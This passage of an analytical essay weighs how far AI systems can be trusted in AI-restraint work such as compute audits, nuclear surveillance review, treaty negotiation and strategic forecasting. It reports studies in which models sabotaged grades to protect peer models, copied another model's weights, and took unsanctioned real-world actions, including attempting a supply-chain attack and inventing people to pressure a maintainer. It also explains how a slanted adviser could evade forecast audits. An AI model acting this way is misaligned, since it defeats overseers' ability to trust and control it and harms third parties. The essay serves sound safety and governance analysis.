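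The reason for this behavior is also unclear. The models may be playing a role, imitating their training data or applying an overly broad idea of harm, and the original researchers don't rule out a real motive to preserve other models. Google DeepMind had earlier found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such language.

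The replication's most useful addition was to replace the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a poor grade. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. This should do little to reassure an inspectorate, which needs an accurate ledger whether the system is protecting a model or the people who work on it.

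Within one family of models, the smaller ones generally protected their peers more. Weak models may be less able to scheme, as Redwood Research argues, but that doesn't guarantee they will report honestly.

For some models, then, the chance of sabotage in such a task could be far above the 20 per cent that was tolerable for a well-checked ledger in the earlier example. An inspectorate can test candidate models and reject those that protect other models. It can also label sites by number and not tell the system what their chips are running or what will happen if some are missing. This second precaution won't work when an AI inspector reads another model's weights or code, because those will show that it is judging an AI.

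Reading a model's reasoning may help more here than it did in AISI's hacking tests. In 99 per cent of cases where the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved in the replication, its reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions, followed by a justification for ignoring them. A person can also check a grade by recalculating it from the financial data, without reading any reasoning.

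### Surveillance footage in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectorates already use AI to help check that states keep their commitments. In 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Somebody has to review the footage that cameras record at nuclear sites between inspections.

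*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a surveillance tool that Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is introducing. Inspectors train a separate model for each camera and area of interest by labelling examples of relevant activity. Each model combines a general image-recognition system with a small classifier. The research team, which includes several IAEA staff, tested the tool at the nuclear inspectorates.

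An AI tool developed by the Joint Research Centre for nuclear safeguards can reduce the events that need close review over six months from 700 to 11, according to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre says that the tool still spots everything that matters and that inspectors keep full control of the outcome. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of a January 2025 workshop, says that AI already helps review footage but can't replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance.

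Inspectors who examine the 11 events can dismiss any false alarms, but a violation the tool missed would be among the other 689. If one of those showed someone removing nuclear material, inspectors who watched a random 50 would have only a 7 per cent chance of seeing it. Sampling works much better for finding a forbidden training run, which takes up a large share of a site's chip-hours, than for finding an event that may last a few minutes. Inspectors can measure how often the tool misses staged events, and a thief would have to evade other checks besides the cameras. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples.

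This is a good precedent for using AI in restraint work, but it is little evidence about systems with doubtful motives. A small classifier trained for one camera can be wrong, but it can't plan or pursue a long-term aim. General-purpose models may be able to do both. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) proposes using large models that handle both images and text to cope with the IAEA's growing volume of footage. The IAEA workshop suggested simple models for well-defined tasks, partly because they are more transparent. An inspectorate worried about sabotage has another reason to prefer simple models, because they are too limited to have aims of their own.

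### When nobody has time to check

Euratom's inspectors, who have months of footage to review, can take their time over 11 events, but armed forces at war may have to act on a system's output within minutes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

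AI's role in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

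Whatever the software did, people can often tell whether a building is a school by looking at a recent photograph or calling someone who knows the area. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check took half an hour (an invented figure), checking them all would take 500 hours, or about 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. An army could find that many people, but it would have to assign them to the job and hold its fire until they had finished.

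In the formula for tolerable doubt, *d* must describe the check people actually carry out. If they approve an entry without looking, *d* is 0, however easy the entry was to check. Most compute accounting leaves time to check. The 400 unregistered chips in the earlier example would need 104 days to complete a forbidden run, long enough for an inspector to visit the building. But a government that thought a run was days from finishing might be tempted to act on an AI system's list without checking it.

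### What a system can do with its access

Checking a report also does not limit what the system does while preparing it. In its July 2026 hacking tests, AISI could easily check the piece of data that the agents had to retrieve, but Claude Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope.

AISI left internet access on and had the developers' safety filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security team discovered the activity through unusual network traffic, and no check of the retrieved data would have revealed it.

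AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. It isn't certain when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world, and nobody had specifically told them to leave real people alone. Mistakes in some of the prompts made the task look impossible to complete without going out of scope, although in other runs the agent misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed. A later AISI evaluation, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, found that in simulated settings OpenAI's newer model attempted this kind of attack more often than its predecessors.

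The formula for expected loss needs a second term to cover this danger. Let *u* be the chance that a system tries to misuse its access, *c* the chance that safeguards stop it, and *A* the loss if they don't. The total is then

*q*(1 − *d*)*L* + *u*(1 − *c*)*A*.

A perfect check of the report makes the first term zero but doesn't change the second. Suppose *u* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.9. For a program that can only read two lists of serial numbers, *A* might be 10, which makes the second term 0.01. For a system that can copy the weights of a rival's best model, *A* might be 10,000, which makes the second term 10. That is ten times the loss people were willing to accept in the earlier examples.

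Theft of model weights by AI inspectors is a realistic concern. Kahn reports that in the peer-preservation research, Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied another model's weights to a different server, even when it ran in software that companies use for real work. An inspector that can send out only "yes" or "no" has little opportunity to steal weights, as long as the restriction holds.

AISI has drawn similar lessons for its own tests. It is restricting internet access and introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It also says evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

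This advice is easy to follow in compute accounting, since an AI system can match serial numbers using copies of the records on a computer with no outside connection. It isn't possible to follow in cyber enforcement, because a system that is supposed to shut down a forbidden data centre needs hacking tools and access to other people's networks, and it could use both against targets that nobody had approved.

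## Negotiation, enforcement and other restraint work that needs strategic judgement

Before an AI system shuts down a forbidden data centre, someone has to decide whether it should. That takes strategic judgement, which means choosing what to aim for and predicting how others will respond, when nobody may know the right answer for years. Negotiating a treaty takes strategic judgement too. The work begins with tasks that any lawyer can check and ends with tasks on which experienced diplomats disagree, and a government might give all of them to the same AI system.

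### One treaty, five tasks

In the earlier example, a foreign ministry had a 200-page draft treaty. Suppose the treaty would bar two rival powers from training any AI model with more than an agreed amount of computing power, and the ministry gives an AI system five jobs.

| Task | What people can check | Who can check it, and how soon | What they can't check in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the draft | Every statement, against the text | Any lawyer, within days | Almost nothing |
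| Find its loopholes | Each loophole that the system reports | Lawyers and engineers, within weeks | Whether it left any out |
| Choose the compute threshold | The arithmetic, such as how many chips a run needs | Engineers, within days | Whether models below the threshold will be safe |
| Predict whether the rival will comply | Forecasts of visible steps, such as admitting inspectors | Anyone, within months | Whether the rival is cheating in secret |
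| Advise how to answer a suspected breach | The evidence of a breach | Inspectors, within weeks if the crisis allows | How the rival will react, and whether another answer would have worked better |

Using an AI system to summarize a 200-page document requires very little trust in its motives, because a lawyer who reads the whole document will notice if the summary leaves out an exception. Finding loopholes requires more trust, because people may not notice one that the system finds but doesn't report.

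Suppose the system then recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations (the figures are invented). Engineers can work out how many chips such a run needs and which existing models took more, but they can't establish that every model trained with less will be safe. That depends partly on how fast training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, a legal run three years from now could produce a model that would take 8 × 10^25 operations today. If it halves every six months, the figure is 64 × 10^25. Experts might defend either assumption, so a system that wanted developers to build a powerful successor would only have to choose the slower rate.

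A threshold can also be too low. Carlsmith points out that restraint is difficult partly because it has to leave room for the alignment research it is supposed to buy time for. If a treaty blocks that research, nobody sees the discoveries it prevented. Governments can raise a low threshold later, but lowering a high one doesn't remove a dangerous model that someone has already trained and copied. The threshold therefore has effects similar to those of alignment research, because it determines which systems developers build, and one of those systems may advise on the next threshold.

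The rival has to accept the number as well. If an AI negotiator returns with an agreement on 10^25, the ministry can decide whether that is good enough, but it can't tell whether the rival would have accepted half that, because only the rival knows and it has no reason to say.

### How a small change in a forecast can reverse a decision

The fourth job is to predict whether the rival will comply. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma people often compare it to. In a stag hunt, each side does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

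In his example, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or hold back. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it and the rival doesn't, 60 per cent if the rival builds it first, and 10 per cent if both hold back. The table shows what your country can expect on average if extinction has a value of 0, a world order led by your country 1, one led by the rival 0.4, and a shared one 0.7. It also assumes that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. These values and the even odds are invented.

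| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country holds back** | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| **Your country rushes** | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is better for your country when

0.63*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) > 0.50*p* + 0.33(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above about 57 per cent. A ministry that puts the chance at 60 per cent should hold back, and one that puts it at 50 per cent should rush. An AI adviser that believed 60 and reported 50 would reverse the decision. Nothing that happened afterwards would expose it, because both forecasts allow for either outcome. Auditors would need about 150 comparable cases to show reliably that events the adviser rated at 50 per cent were happening 60 per cent of the time.

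Carlsmith warns that forecasts of cheating can be self-fulfilling, so even a false one might come true. A ministry that expects its rival to cheat may start to rush, which gives the rival a reason to rush too. Carlsmith also notes that a country whose leaders don't believe in the danger may rush regardless of what anyone else does, so the forecaster has to judge what those leaders really think.

Now suppose the ministry signs the treaty, and a year later 400 of the rival's chips are missing from the register. The ministry could ask for an explanation, demand an inspection, impose sanctions or disable a data centre. A forbidden run on so few chips would take months, which leaves time for an inspection. But nobody can repeat the crisis to compare the responses. If the ministry imposes sanctions and the rival then accounts for the chips, the sanctions may have worked, or the chips may have been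 in a warehouse and would have turned up anyway. If the ministry disables a data centre that was doing permitted work, the treaty may collapse even if the ministry apologises.

The last three jobs are largely fuzzy tasks, like the judgements behind an overall safety assessment. If reviewers catch half of all slanted recommendations, and a bad threshold does as much damage as a false safety assessment, the formula for tolerable doubt puts the highest acceptable chance of sabotage at 0.002 for both these jobs and safety assessments. But governments could do these jobs without AI, as diplomats have negotiated limits and responded to breaches before. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to do all of their work without AI.

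### Whether safe help can be enough

A government could give an AI system the first two jobs and leave the other three to people. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to think such limited help would be safe but wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. He expects five other developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining it. Restraint by every powerful developer would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere.

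He therefore thinks that only a pivotal act, one drastic enough to stop all the other developers, would be enough. To show how much power that takes, he uses the example of destroying every GPU (the type of chip on which most AI runs), although he doesn't advocate it. He asks, in effect, why people haven't already done something more modest without AI if that would be enough. He compares the safest systems to a sponge, which harms nobody but doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

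His second argument is that people can't check the output of a system powerful enough to succeed, because its plan will rely on something they don't know. The system also considers options that never occur to them, and its plan has to work in a world they only partly understand. In the treaty example, officials might understand every step of a plan to disable a data centre and still not know what the rival's generals would do next.

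Carlsmith takes his reply from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), who argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that no single act has to be decisive. AI systems could shorten the period of danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and by using up resources that a hostile AI would need to grow explosively. Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", to which many people and AI systems contribute. Christiano also rejects the second argument, because in almost every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than producing one.

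Small contributions can add up. If ten improvements in monitoring each cut the chance of a successful secret breach by 10 per cent, together they cut it by 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). But all ten would help detect training runs above the threshold. If the threshold is too high, a developer can legally train a dangerous model below it, and the ten improvements offer no protection.

Yudkowsky assumes that governments won't hold everyone back by ordinary political means, so the AI has to supply the power to do it. A treaty that the major states were willing to enforce would remove much of the need for a drastic act. Christiano assumes instead that AI will become useful well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, which leaves time for modest contributions to matter.

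Christiano's reply also describes what *aligned* AI systems could do, so it doesn't by itself justify using systems whose motives are in doubt. People can make up for some of that missing trust by testing a satellite tracker or a program that matches serial numbers. His point about checking is weaker for strategy, because a ministry can't rerun a crisis the way engineers can build a second prototype. Christiano expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions about alignment, because experience won't correct their mistakes in time. Experience won't correct a badly chosen threshold in time either.

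### How easily an adviser could persuade officials

Officials who can't check a recommendation may judge it by how convincing it sounds, which is a poor guide to whether it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money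 for charity.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been how much they said. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false.

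Covert persuasion was far weaker than open persuasion in an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

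Neither experiment tested officials taking advice, but an official who asks for a recommendation on the threshold is similar to the people who had the open conversation, because both discuss a single topic with a system that argues for an answer. The 1-point result is more relevant to an AI assistant that slants its replies while helping with other work. It offers limited reassurance to a treaty team, because its members would bring up the subject every day.

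Officials should also be harder to persuade than volunteers in an online survey, because they know the subject and have colleagues who will argue with them. Knowledge helped only a little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among the less informed. Time helped much more, with the effect of the AI conversations falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up five to ten months later. A ministry may therefore recover from one misleading conversation during a year of negotiation, but not when a minister has to respond to a suspected breach the same afternoon.

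Warning officials that the system may be trying to persuade them might not protect them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and telling them in advance that it would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested 60 British policy positions, found that disclosing the intent to persuade did reduce persuasion. One of its warnings showed people the chatbot's actual instructions. A ministry can't give a warning that precise, because it doesn't know whether its adviser has a hidden aim or what that aim would be.

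People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it.

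A ministry could therefore ask for written advice with a source for every factual claim, and have a member of staff argue the opposite case. The advice would have to be very short, because *Just the Facts* found that roughly halving the length of the AI's side of the conversation did not detectably reduce its effect, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues cut replies to less than a fifth of their usual length and also slowed them down.

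These experiments may also exaggerate what AI persuasion does in practice. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of comparable effects outside the experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Tadepalli considers persuasion one of the few fuzzy tasks for which researchers can compare test results with real events, and takes the gap between them as a warning about tests of other fuzzy tasks. Strategic advice is also a fuzzy task, so the warning applies to tests of it.

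### Tests of strategic judgement

Tests of strategic judgement lack agreed right answers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, say that theirs has none. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, instead measured what seven models tended to recommend. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, alliances and cooperation. The cooperation scenarios were about whether a state should join, break or enforce an agreement.

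Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful. Jensen and colleagues wrote the scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B" and then put in the names of real countries. All the models showed some bias towards particular countries, and they often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

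A ministry can use the same method without knowing the right answer. It could describe the 400 missing chips to its AI adviser twice, once as the rival's and once as its own, and see whether the recommended response changes. If it does, the ministry would need to find out why. If it doesn't, the advice could still be wrong, or the adviser could have recognised the case from other details.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how models behave over a whole crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

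No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving way, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A model with that tendency would be a poor adviser on a suspected treaty breach, where the best response might be to accept an embarrassing explanation.

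The models usually predicted each other well in games without a deadline, but some of their forecasts failed badly when time was short. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, which Gemini cited when it predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. A rival's good record under a treaty may likewise be weak evidence of what it will do when it thinks it is about to lose a race.

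The models played leaders rather than advisers, and their opponents were other models instead of human governments. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Earlier evidence points in a similar direction. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues found that most models did little to calm a conflict even in neutral scenarios, with GPT-4 as the exception. But Jensen and colleagues cite another war-game study in which using AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

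Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed a bias from the international relations literature, which pays more attention to how states escalate than to how they de-escalate. If so, the models' advice could be dangerous even if they had no hidden aim. An official reading it would struggle to tell whether the system was hostile, biased by its training data, or right.

### Forecasting, where events supply the score

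People can check forecasts better than other parts of strategic advice, because they can eventually compare a forecast with what happened. Carlsmith notes that forecasting offers unusually concrete, numerical feedback, which developers can use to train AI systems and to judge them.

A good forecasting record would be strong evidence that a system is competent, but weaker evidence that it would give an honest forecast about a treaty. One common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is 60 per cent, an honest forecast scores 0.24 on average and a false one of 50 per cent scores 0.25. A system that told this lie once in 200 forecasts would worsen its average by 0.00005, which nobody would notice. Yet the same lie reversed the ministry's decision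 about whether to hold back.

Examiners may never be able to score some treaty questions, and they may score others wrongly. If the rival secretly trains a forbidden model and nobody finds out, the examiners will mark a forecast of compliance as correct. This would reward forecasters for predicting what inspectors will find instead of what the rival will do.

The ministry can get more from forecasting by asking its adviser to turn a recommendation into predictions with dates. Instead of saying "The rival will probably comply", the adviser could give probabilities that the rival will admit inspectors within 30 days, hand over its chip records by March, and keep power use at a declared site within an agreed range. If the adviser is wrong about most of these, officials will have reason within months to doubt its general view. A rival that was cheating carefully would also take all three steps,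 so officials would still have to judge how much the steps reveal about secret cheating.

Predictions about responses are harder to score. The adviser might say that sanctions have a 40 per cent chance of ending the suspected breach within 90 days and an inspection has a 70 per cent chance. If the ministry chooses the inspection, nobody can score the forecast about sanctions. An adviser that wanted to steer the ministry away from sanctions could therefore understate their chances without risk to its forecasting record.

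### Who chooses the advisers, the options and the aims

Consulting several AI systems helps if their mistakes and aims differ. Payne's models came from three companies, but none of them ever conceded anything. A ministry that considered them independent and asked all three how to handle a crisis could have mistaken this shared habit for a well-supported conclusion. Disagreement between advisers is more useful because it shows officials which assumption to investigate.

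Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently advanced systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, even if people had set them to check one another. In his example, one AI wants paper clips and another wants staples, and the checker approves a dangerous design in return for a share of the universe. He says systems of human-level intelligence couldn't make this kind of bargain, so it is a reason not to rely on competing advisers indefinitely, but a weak objection to using them now.

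Officials can also limit an AI adviser's influence by listing the possible responses before they consult it. If the adviser draws up the list, it can leave out an inspection, and officials may then debate sanctions and sabotage without noticing the omission. They can reduce the harm from a bad threshold by starting low and requiring both governments to agree to each increase. This may slow useful research, but it avoids letting one recommendation permit a system that nobody can withdraw.

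People should choose the aims in any case, because that choice can affect the decision more than the forecast does. In the example of the two countries, the value of 0.4 for a world order led by the rival was a political judgement. If officials raise it to 0.8, and the value of a shared order to 0.9, they should hold back whenever the chance that the rival will hold back is above about 23 per cent, instead of 57 per cent. An adviser that chose those values itself would have settled the decision before making any forecast. Carlsmith notes that many forms of international restraint concentrate power, and that restraint can also give up ground to authoritarian states. A government cannot use an adviser's forecasting record to decide how much of either to accept in return for a lower risk of extinction.

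Aims and methods are hard to separate in practice, because a threshold reflects both a technical estimate and a view of how much danger is acceptable. The ministry can ask the system to predict the consequences of several thresholds and have people choose among them, but those people need to understand the predictions. Carlsmith warns that delegating safety work to AI can weaken human understanding and control even when the systems behave as intended. Diplomats therefore need to keep doing some of the work without an AI adviser if the ministry wants them to be able to challenge its advice.
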